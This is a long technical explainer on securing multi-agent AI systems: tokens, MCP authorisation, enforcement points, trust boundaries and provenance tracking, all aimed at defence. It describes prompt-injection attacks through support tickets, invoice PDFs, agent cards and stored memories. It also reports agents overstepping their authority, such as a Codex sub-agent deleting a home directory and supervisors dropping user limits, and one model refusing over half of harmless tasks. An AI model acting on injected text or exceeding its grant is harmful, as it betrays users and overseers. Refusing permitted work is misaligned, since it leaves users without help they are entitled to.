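Transaction tokens were close to becoming a standard in late November 2026. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, had reached consensus on draft 11. The draft was waiting for a write-up, and the group planned to submit it for the IETF's approval in December. An extension for agents is much less advanced. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft from April, proposes adding one field for the agent that acts and another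 for the person or system that started it.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

MCP matters more in practice because so many agents already use it to reach their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's developer kits at more than 400 million a month. The 2026-07-28 revision went live on that date and was still the latest listed on the project's blog in mid-November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

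The Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that agents reach over the web should follow it, but servers that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it directly should not, and get their credentials from their environment instead.

Where the rules apply, their strongest protection is that each token works at only one server. An agent must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. The server also must not pass the agent's token on to another system. For example, a tool server that needs to call the payments system must get a separate token.

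This limits where a token works, but not who can use it. Under the rules, agents send their tokens as bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it at the server it was meant for.

The rules also let an agent's permissions grow during a job. When a token does not cover an action, the server can reply with the permissions the action requires. An agent acting for a user should then request a new token that includes those permissions and all the ones it requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for long-running work, and it does keep an agent from losing old permissions when it gains new ones. But an agent that starts the morning reading one invoice could have permission to read files, send email and request payments by the afternoon. Starting each task with a new, narrow token would prevent this.

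Tabata counts six refinements to authorisation in the July revision and says that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. One requires an agent to check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply identifies it. A now-stable extension lets a company use its own login system to control centrally which tool servers its staff can reach. Neither the check nor the extension adds a way to narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

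Many tool servers don't follow even the basic rules. In a 2026 measurement cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi's paper, from August 2026, asks what all these mechanisms have to achieve together under the untrusted-model assumption. They consider four threats:

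- An attacker uses a hijacked agent as a confused deputy.
- An attacker steals a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- Injected text makes an agent obtain or use permissions beyond those its task needs.
- An attacker compromises a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the task needs.

They derive eight requirements from these. The last column gives their assessment of MCP's rules, and lists both answers where the paper's tables disagree.

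| Requirement | What it demands | Do MCP's rules provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance of authority | Each step traces back, cryptographically, to a person's grant | Partly |
| Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| Sender-constrained credentials | A stolen token is useless elsewhere | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire as soon as practical | Yes |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly, or no |
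| Revocation | Cancellation promptly reaches whatever enforces the limits | Partly, or no |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain | No, or partly |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary software decides what to allow | Partly |

"Partly" seems generous for sender-constrained credentials, because MCP ties a token to the server that receives it, not to the agent that sends it.

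Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three popular libraries for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none met any of the eight requirements by default, and that all three were open to all four threats. They rated MCP as open to three of the threats and partly protected against the fourth, token theft.

The evidence behind those ratings is uneven. They ran LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, to test whether it carried out forbidden tool calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen they only inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. A bad rating also means less than it might seem to, because none of the three libraries claims to be an authorisation system. It shows that developers have to add the missing checks themselves. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which they cite, supports this, finding that LangGraph and two other toolkits did not, by default,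 recheck each call with its actual values before running it.

No existing standard meets all eight requirements. Token exchange and macaroons handle provenance, SPIFFE handles rotation, and DPoP and mutual TLS bind a token to its holder, but according to Dantuluri and Sundi, no standard yet combines these for one agent delegating to another.

### The broker experiment

To show that the pieces could work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote an authorisation broker in about 160 lines of Python. To delegate, an agent asks the broker for a new token. The broker narrows the permission, ties the token to the receiving agent, gives it a short lifetime and signs it with a keyed hash. Only that receiving agent can delegate the token further. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the signature, the sender, the caveats and whether anyone has revoked the token or any token it came from.

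In the baseline used for comparison, the first agent received one broad bearer token and passed it unchanged to its sub-agents, and the model itself decided whether an action was allowed. All four threats succeeded against the baseline, and the broker blocked all four. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a caveat or using a token derived from a revoked one.

Across 2,000 randomised scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions under the baseline and an average of 1.5 under the broker.

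Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a vendor, built the baseline themselves, used a synthetic environment with no live model, and haven't released the code. These choices matter a lot for the headline comparison, because a baseline whose token opens everything will always reach everything, and a broker that permits only the assigned task will always reach only what that task needs. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the simulation. Many companies fall between these two extremes. In the invoice example, for instance, the payments agent's key could never open the employee's mailbox.

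Dantuluri and Sundi stress that the damage stays the same size as the company adds more systems, and this should carry over to real companies. But a small number of actions is not necessarily safe, because a hijacked agent needs only one, such as "prepare any payment", to do harm.

The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, some random and some altered copies of real ones. The random tokens are a weak test, because even if the signature were only 128 bits long, the chance of guessing it in 200,000 attempts would be less than one in 10³³. The altered copies are a better test, because they could reveal a field that the program does not check.

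Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each new token about 5.4. A company's broker would usually run on another machine, so the network would add a much longer delay, though probably still much shorter than the time the model takes to write its reply. Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running the broker and the identity system.

### Why enforcement belongs outside the model

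A policy enforcement point is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. In the invoice example, it would receive the payments agent's call with the amount, invoice number and account. It would check the token, compare each value with what the token permits, and either forward the call to the payments system or refuse it. If hidden text in the PDF had changed the account number, the enforcement point would refuse the call even if the text had convinced the agent.

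Dantuluri and Sundi consider an enforcement point outside the model the decisive requirement. If the model did the checking instead, the token could still be narrow, short-lived and tied to its holder, but a model that had just read the attacker's text would decide whether those limits applied. The other seven requirements produce good evidence about a request, and the enforcement point makes the outcome depend on that evidence. It is useful even when the evidence is poor, since the £10,000 limit works without any of the tokens in this section.

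It still needs that evidence for anything more precise. An enforcement point that applies its rules correctly will still allow the wrong request if the token is stolen or too broad. It also depends on three assumptions that a company has to check itself.

The first is sound attestation. In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token worked because the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to. They had expected this, because a sender-constrained token is only as secure as the process that tells agents apart, which can be weak on employees' laptops.

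The policy also has to be correct, because an enforcement point will apply even a bad rule. In the *DelegateGuard* tests, for instance, one destination added for convenience let most of the attacks through. A policy can also permit too much if its names for actions are too broad. The broker in the tests received each action as a tool and a resource, but a real broker has to translate tool calls into that form. "Query the supplier database" might mean reading one account number or deleting every supplier, and if the policy uses the same name for both, an agent allowed to do the first is also allowed to do the second.

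Finally, the agent must have no route around the enforcement point. A developer may have left an old API key in the payments agent's configuration file, or the assistant agent may control a browser in which Maria is already logged in to the payments system. Someone may have connected a second tool server to the same database. It is safest if only the enforcement point holds credentials that the payments system accepts, so that the system rejects any agent that calls it directly. The company can test this by trying to make a payment without going through the enforcement point, using everything the payments agent has access to, including its keys and network connection.

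## Trust boundaries between agents

An enforcement point checks the requests that reach the payments system, but by then the agents have already exchanged several messages. One company owns all three agents in the invoice example, but letting them ask each other for anything is risky because they read different material and hold different permissions. The assistant agent reads email from anyone who knows Maria's address. The payments agent reads no outside email, but it can release money. If each agent does whatever another asks, a stranger who hijacks the assistant agent can also use the payments agent's permissions. In any group that works this way, an attacker who hijacks the most exposed agent can do as much damage as the most powerful one.

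### A support ticket that enlisted a stronger agent

Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this with Now Assist, a set of AI agents that ServiceNow sells for work such as running help desks. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

Costello tested ServiceNow's agents with its protection against prompt injection switched on. Costello created a user who could open support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and used that account to plant instructions in a ticket. An administrator then asked a fairly harmless agent to categorise the ticket. The instructions led that agent to use a second agent, which could read and change records, to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. In other tests, similar instructions led agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights or email records outside the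 organisation.

Three default settings made this possible. The language model supported agent discovery, which lets agents find others that can help with a task. Agents deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team automatically. Each agent became discoverable as soon as someone published it. An administrator could therefore unintentionally connect an agent that reads tickets to one that edits records.

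Checking the requester's permissions would not have stopped the attack, because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the job, and that administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket. In the formula for effective authority, the action was within R and A but outside T, since categorising one ticket doesn't require copying another, and nothing enforced T.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and revised its documentation to explain the risk. Costello largely agreed, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". That reasonably answers whether the software was broken, but it is a weaker defence of the defaults, because Costello also found that most users, and even administrators, don't know that the components matching agents to tasks exist. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, so it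 benefits from the alarm, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* misplaces the fault by describing the low-privileged agents as malicious, since the first agent was an ordinary one that had read a ticket containing a prompt injection.

AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams according to their task, and having a person review each action by a powerful tool. Separate teams would have blocked this attack with little loss of function, because an agent that categorises tickets doesn't need to contact one that edits records. They help less in the invoice example, where the assistant agent has a good reason to contact the payments agent. The company has to allow those messages and check what they contain.

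### Limits that disappear without an attacker

Agents can also lose track of a user's limits even when everyone involved is trying to help. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for their own approval. In one, the user asks the agents to check pending supplier payments and draft a payment batch, but to issue nothing until the user approves. The agents can see the tool that issues payments alongside the drafting tools. None of the tasks contains an injected instruction or a malicious agent.

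The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, to networks of peers that hand work to each other, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work among other agents. These are averages over five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors and workers | 97.1% | 11.7% |

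When supervisors restate a task for their workers, they preserve the goal better than the limits. More than seven in ten of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff. The share of tasks with an unauthorised action rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause.

When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, 24.9% of tasks in the hierarchies included an unauthorised action, compared with 1.0% when Sol filled every role and about 9% when Nano did. Sol often left out the user's restriction when it restated a task. Even then, Sol workers seldom took the forbidden action, but Nano workers took it more often. A company that tested only Sol and then switched to Nano workers to save money would not have seen this risk in its tests.

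Xu and colleagues connect their results to an incident in July 2026, when a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed this and traced it to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. The tasks in *MasDrift* are synthetic, but the deletion at least shows that a sub-agent can go far beyond its user's request in real use.

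### Sending, authorising and executing

Designers can place boundaries more precisely by separating three powers that they often give to an agent together. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe each with its own structure:

- The communication graph records which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorisation hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers who can approve it together.
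- The execution graph records who can ask a tool to perform the action, and whether the tool checks for approval first.

For the £12,400 cleaning payment, the three powers might be divided like this:

| | Can send messages about it to | Can authorise it | Can ask the payments system to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agent | Records agent, payments agent | No | No |
| Records agent | Assistant agent | No | No |
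| Payments agent | Assistant agent, finance manager | No | Yes |
| Finance manager | Anyone in the company | Yes | No |

Nobody in the table can both approve and submit the payment. The assistant agent can report that the manager has approved it, but cannot approve anything itself. In the ServiceNow case, sending a message was enough to trigger a protected action because the second agent's tools ran without requiring approval.

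In Zhu and colleagues' design, an approval is a set of digital signatures on a specific claim. Before acting, the tool checks that the signatures are recent, that they cover this action, object and version of the record, and that the signers include one of the permitted groups. Multiple signatures from the same signer count as one.

### How many signers an attacker needs

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of independent signers whose compromise lets an attacker produce a valid approval for a false claim. If 𝒬(x) is the collection of groups that can approve action x, and |Q| is the number of signers in a group Q, then

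κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all Q in 𝒬(x)

If only the finance manager can approve the cleaning payment, the only permitted group has one member, so κ = 1. If any two of the manager, a deputy and the controller can approve it, the permitted groups are {manager, deputy}, {manager, controller} and {deputy, controller}. The smallest has two members, so κ = 2.

Exceptions can undo the benefit. If the company keeps the two-of-three rule but lets the controller approve alone in an emergency, the cut falls back to 1 for every payment the exception covers. Letting any one of the three approve would also give a cut of 1, and the attacker would have three possible targets.

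Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each signer, independently. With one signer, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. Requiring two of three signers lowers that to about 0.7% (3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.05). Both this calculation and the authority cut depend on the signers being independent. Zhu and colleagues assume that signers don't share credentials and that honest signers never approve unsupported false claims.

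Requiring several signatures assumes that an attacker has to compromise each signer separately, which is hard to defend when the signers are agents. The company might require both the records agent and the payments agent to sign a £9,000 payment, so that on paper an attacker has to compromise two signers. But if both agents run the same model and read the supplier's PDF, one piece of hidden text might persuade them both to sign, without the attacker having to steal a key. The company should therefore count them as one signer. A better second signature would come from ordinary software that looks up the account number in the supplier database, because text in the PDF can't change how that software works.

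Requiring more signers can also stop legitimate work. In one of Zhu and colleagues' studies, under a rule requiring two of three signers, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified. In a separate study, Llama 4 Maverick completed every justified action under the same rule, so how much legitimate work the rule blocks seems to depend heavily on the model.

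### Does it matter which agents a message passes through?

Some designers try to make a group of agents safer by changing which agents communicate with each other. Zhu and colleagues tested this in two ways, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick. Each task contained a claim that might be false, such as that someone had approved an expense.

In the first test, the message travelled by different routes but reached the final agent with the same wording. The researchers had defined a large effect in advance as at least ten percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Across 120 tasks, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed an effect that large. Any effect of the route was probably small, though the test doesn't rule one out.

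In the second test the agents along the way could rewrite the message. The route then made a difference, but not a consistent one. For one approval rule, switching from route A to route D changed how often the system carried out an action based on a false claim:

| Model | Same wording, same 30 tasks | Agents may rewrite the message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No change | 33.3 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3 points higher | 16.7 points lower |
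| Nemotron 3 Super | No change | No change |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3 points higher | 6.7 points higher |

The results suggest that a company should worry more about how intermediate agents change the wording than about the shape of the network. For the cleaning invoice, that is a reason to carry the amount and the account number in a transaction token. The results don't support a rule such as "use fewer intermediaries", because the two routes differed in several ways besides length.

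### What a gate at the tool can and cannot stop

Zhu and colleagues also tested how agents respond to a false claim with an invalid approval. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials, Llama in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool rejected all 257 requests.

The perfect record was expected, because the researchers programmed the tool to reject invalid approvals and gave the agents no way around it. It is more useful to know that two of the four systems requested a forbidden action about half the time. Completed payments alone would make all four look equally safe, so a company should log refused requests as well as completed actions. A sudden increase in refusals might mean that somebody has hijacked an agent, or that a new model follows the rules less reliably than the old one.

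After each refusal, the researchers showed the agent the current official record and let it choose again. In all 257 cases, it took a safe step, such as seeking confirmation. It may therefore help if the payments system includes the relevant facts when it refuses a request, as long as the requester is allowed to see them. A bare error message gives the agent little information for choosing its next step.

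The gate fails when enough signers are compromised. In a test with Llama, no false claim led to an action while the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut. Once the attacker controlled enough, every false claim led to one, because the approvals were valid and the tool had no independent way to check the facts. Only Llama passed the screening for this test, partly because the screening excluded models that behaved too cautiously. The result therefore illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how other models behave.

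### Agents that describe their own abilities

In larger systems, an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, may have to choose which agent to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common method. Software converts the task and each agent's description in the registry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, scores how similar each description is to the task, and gives the job to the agent with the highest score. Because the score only measures how well the description fits the task, the software may choose an agent that can't do the work.

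Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, uses a standard description of each agent called an agent card. A card lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements, and much of it is free text that goes straight into the orchestrator's prompt. The card can therefore deliver a prompt injection before the agent it describes has done anything.

A digital signature on the card solves part of the problem. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), A2A makes signing optional and recommends that programs verify a signature when there is one. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) treats the lack of compulsory signing as a weakness that lets attackers tamper with cards. If an orchestrator accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can alter a signed card and remove its signature. A company can close this gap for its own agents by rejecting every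 unsigned card.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that even a correctly signed agent card can contain false claims about what the agent can do. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Reviewers judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, included a sentence saying that it "should be the top recommendation". The reviewers read only the cards and did not test the agents, so some of the other 282 cards may also contain false claims.

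The researchers then screened the cards with language models. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad cards and wrongly flagged 14 good ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the good ones. On 260 artificial attacks, detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. Screening seems most useful for agents from unknown sources. A company with forty agents of its own can have someone write each description, test the agent against it and store the result in the registry.

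### Sending the contract to the wrong reviewer

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when an orchestrator has to rely only on agents' own accounts of their abilities. In a simulated workflow from *EAIR*, a company wants to sign a software contract worth $180,000 a year. A legal specialist agent, a commercial specialist agent and a generalist agent each offer to review it, stating how capable they are and how long they will take. Only the legal agent can open the company policies needed to recognise the contract's worst defect, a clause that allows personal data to be stored outside Europe without the required safeguards.

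The orchestrator chose a reviewer without those policies in 149 of 240 runs. The legal agent caught the clause in 84.1% of its reviews, while the generalist caught it in 35.4%. All ten models misrouted some contracts, at rates from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3.

Exaggeration doesn't explain very well why the generalist got the job. Ma and colleagues compared the agents' ratings of themselves with their scores when working alone, and the generalist's ratings were about right on average. The commercial agent exaggerated most but got only about 5% of the work. The legal agent had instructions to quote a realistic estimate of several days, while the orchestrator had a twelve-hour deadline.

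Changes to the workflow support the same reading. In the standard version, the orchestrator chose wrongly in 23 of 30 runs. A written registry of the agents' tested abilities reduced the error rate by 23.3 percentage points, while relaxing the orchestrator's deadline reduced it by 56.7. Better information about abilities helps, but an orchestrator facing a tight deadline may still choose the agent that promises to finish on time. If only one agent has the necessary evidence, the workflow should require review by that agent rather than let the orchestrator choose.

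Later steps caught most of the errors. Only six runs ended with the clause undetected, no sign of risk left in the summary, and the contract let through by the approval agent. This was partly luck, because the approval agent learned the reviewer's identity in only nine runs, so it usually couldn't tell a lawyer's "no problems found" from a generalist's.

Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow by blocking signature until there was evidence of a proper legal review of that particular contract. In 20 new runs, the system signed nothing and sent every contract to a person. This was correct, because every contract contained the defects. But a system that sent all contracts to a person regardless of quality would have scored just as well, so the retest can't show whether the repaired workflow would let a good contract through.

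### When other agents disagree

An orchestrator that consults several agents can still act on a bad answer. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, three on the user's side and one with a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction. Across 16 combinations of model and software, when another sub-agent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

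The labels shown to the orchestrator contributed to this. They named the model each sub-agent supposedly ran and indicated whether it belonged to the same family as the orchestrator's own. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky answer. Of the three defences tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently. A company still needs to know which agent did what, but it can supply that information to the log and the enforcement software and leave it out of the orchestrator's prompt.

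The 72.0% figure suggests that a second opinion is a poor boundary if the orchestrator can ignore it. The figure does not measure harm. Orchestrators acted on contradicted answers most often in the systems that ended up causing the least damage, so some of those answers must have done little harm. For an action such as changing a supplier's bank account, disagreement should stop the work until software or a person has checked the facts.

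### What the checks cost

Free collaboration has benefits. In *MasDrift*, supervisors completed 110 more tasks per thousand than peer networks did, but unauthorised actions also occurred in 110 more tasks per thousand. On those figures, switching to supervisors without adding checks makes sense only if the harm from an unauthorised action is, on average, smaller than the value of a completed task. That might be true of internal drafts but is very unlikely for payments, and Xu and colleagues classed 99% of the actions reserved in their tasks as irreversible.

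They also tested whether checks could prevent the harm while keeping the benefit. One method compared every tool call with the user's original request. A separate agent read only that request and the list of tools, then wrote down what the user had allowed, so the other agents' messages couldn't change the rules. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model but didn't eliminate them, and it lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall.

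The other method passed the rules down from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow but never widen them. It stopped every unauthorised action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and reduced completion by as much as 36.3 points. The agents handing over work couldn't predict what the next one would need, so they narrowed the rules too far.

Attenuation kept the agents within the user's limits, but letting models decide how far to narrow the rules made the system much less useful. In the token exchange for the cleaning invoice, the authorisation server bases that decision on company policy, which should avoid much of the problem if the policy fits the task.

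The 1.6-point loss would probably be larger in a real office, because the experiment automatically approved every confirmation request. Real employees would take time to answer, refuse some requests and perhaps start approving without reading. The check also increased token use by 6.6% to 19.3%, which a company would pay for on every job.

A company can reduce this overhead by checking only messages that would give the sender something it lacks. A boundary between two copies of the records agent is useless if they have the same permissions and read the same material. When the assistant agent asks whether an order exists, the database only has to apply Maria's permissions. When the agent asks for a payment, the request needs the full set of checks, because it would send money out of the company and may be based on text from a stranger. Agents can pass a draft contract among themselves under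 light controls, as long as none of them can sign it or send it out.

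## Provenance: where instructions, facts and records came from

Provenance is a record of where an instruction, fact or action came from and what happened to it on the way. The payments system can be stricter with requests based on a stranger's text only if it can recognise them. This is difficult because a request from another agent is usually a few sentences written by a model, and nothing in them shows which parts came from Maria, the supplier database or the PDF.

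### Four kinds of provenance

For the cleaning invoice, the company may need to know who asked for the payment, where the account number came from, who approved the payment, and what chain of events led the payments system to act. A short summary can omit all four. For example, the finance manager might receive this: "Approved cleaning invoice 881, £12,400, account confirmed. Please release."

| Provenance of | What happened | What the summary leaves |
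|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Maria asked for the invoice to be settled; hidden text in the PDF asked for a new account | One request, apparently all Maria's |
| The fact | The account number came from the PDF, not the supplier database | "Account confirmed" |
| The approval | Maria said the cleaners had done a good job; nobody approved the payment | "Approved" |
| The action | The assistant agent got no reply to its first request and sent a second | One ordinary request |

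The tokens in a delegation chain can record who made a request and which agents passed it on, but they don't record where details in the request, such as an account number, came from unless somebody designs them to.

A more careful model would write better summaries, but it could not by itself tell whether an instruction in a document came from someone entitled to give it. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves this by comparing two runs in which an agent reads exactly the same document. In one run the author is entitled to request the action, and in the other the author is an attacker. Any fixed rule based only on the text and the user's request must make the same decision in both runs, so it either obeys the attacker or refuses the legitimate author. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of authorship kept outside the text.

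### Label, carry, check

Information-flow tracking keeps such a record by attaching labels to data. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work on computer security in the 1970s. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, are the origin of most current versions for agents. Applied to the cleaning invoice, the method has three steps:

1. **Label each input by its source.** Maria's instruction and the supplier database are trusted, and the PDF is untrusted because an outsider wrote it. A second label lists who may read each item.
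2. **Carry the labels through every derived value.** If the software computes z from x and y, then z gets the label ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). The symbol ⊔, called "join", means the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. For readers, the join is the intersection, so only people who may read both x and y may read z.
3. **Check the labels before a sensitive action.** The payments system accepts an account number from the supplier database and refuses one from the PDF, even if the two requests look equally convincing.

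In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe two rules they consider enough for most tools. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and every argument that matters, came from trusted data. A tool that sends data out may run if it meets that condition or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data.

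The second step causes trouble with language models. Once a model has read the PDF, everything it writes counts as derived from the PDF, even a harmless question to the records agent, and soon the model can't do anything.

CaMeL avoids this with two models. The first is given only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and plans the work by writing a short Python program. The program might extract the invoice number, look up the order, and request payment to the account on file. The second model extracts values from the PDF but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which sources, and checks the rules before each tool call. Text in the PDF can therefore change an extracted value or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

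*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can refer to without reading. The planner can open a variable if it has to, but its own context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what it can do next. It can also ask a second model for an answer in a fixed format, such as a number. FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, when it was given suitable rules. Practical attacks succeeded once the rules were switched off, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

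These rules depend on data being labelled correctly when it enters the system. If a clerk copies an account number from a fraudulent PDF into the supplier database, the number becomes trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that the rules don't catch a model's own mistakes. If a model misreads a digit in a trusted record, the wrong number is still labelled as trusted.

### What tracking costs in useful work

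Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind had reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison with an unprotected agent unfair, because both agents work alone and nobody would let an unprotected agent do that. Real products ask a person before each consequential action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that did this finished 24.3% of tasks without needing to ask. Basic tracking raised the figure to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1%, and Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, PRUDENTIA, to 59.1%.

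PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can choose steps that comply. It can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but it also covers an eleventh job hidden at the bottom, so the user needs to read the email carefully. The experiments were based on the assumption that people would stop malicious actions, so they don't measure this risk.

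Protecting each agent separately is not enough to protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept this text away from their planning models. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as its user's instruction. The planner then added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

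Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. One part contains instructions and must not depend on the output of any tool. The other contains values that the receiving planner can pass on but not read, with their labels still attached. The interpreter enforces the split. In the table, each cell gives the result without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
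|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

On average, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% and then to zero, but two older models account for nearly all of that improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without help, so on this benchmark a company using it would have lost 20.6 percentage points of completed work for no measured gain. But the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as evidence of general robustness. The case for tracking depends on attackers who adapt, and this test did not include them.

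The drop in task completion also varies with the type of work. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only eight points. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test, which makes its figures look worse than they should. On the other 45, multi-CaMeL reduced completion from 91.1% to 84.4%. Most failures under CaMeL happened because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data, which works much better for a request like "pay this invoice" than for one like "do whatever this email asks".

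CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies that don't involve copying data. For example, if a program marks a payment as urgent only when a PDF contains a certain word, the marking depends on the PDF even though the program copied nothing from it. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses weaker tracking so that agents can do more useful work. The model reads everything, and software checks each tool call just before it runs by matching every argument against values seen earlier. Across eight benchmarks, *PACE* had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced completed work by at most three points. The check for protected data recognises exact copies and some re-encodings, but misses paraphrases, translations and text split into pieces. It should therefore work well for an account number and poorly for a reworded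 redundancy plan. The tested version can also restore calls that one of its two checks has blocked, so the paper's formal guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt replace the labels "trusted" and "untrusted" with the names of the people who influenced an action, and allow the action only if all of them have permission to take it. In the formula for effective authority, this makes R the intersection of all their permissions instead of the requester's alone. A company can reuse the permissions it already has. But the cleaning firm influenced the payment through its PDF and has no permissions at the company, so a strict reading of the rule would block the payment. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep the PDF out of the decision and pay the amount on the order. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do not claim that the design preserves usefulness, and their AgentDojo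 runs covered only tasks that read data.

### Memory needs the same labels

An agent can store text from a stranger in its memory and later use it in an unrelated task. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent recalls a planted note weeks later, when the user asks about backups, and the note makes it send data to the attacker. Filters on incoming email can't catch the note at that point because it comes from the agent's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented memories about a user for use in later sessions.

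Agents often store summaries instead of the original text, which makes it even harder to tell where a memory came from. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a web page contains a suggestion to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitoring. The agent saves this as "user workflow memory", which drops the suspicious wording and makes the suggestion look like the user's own habit. A filter that searches memories for malicious language would find only an ordinary sentence.

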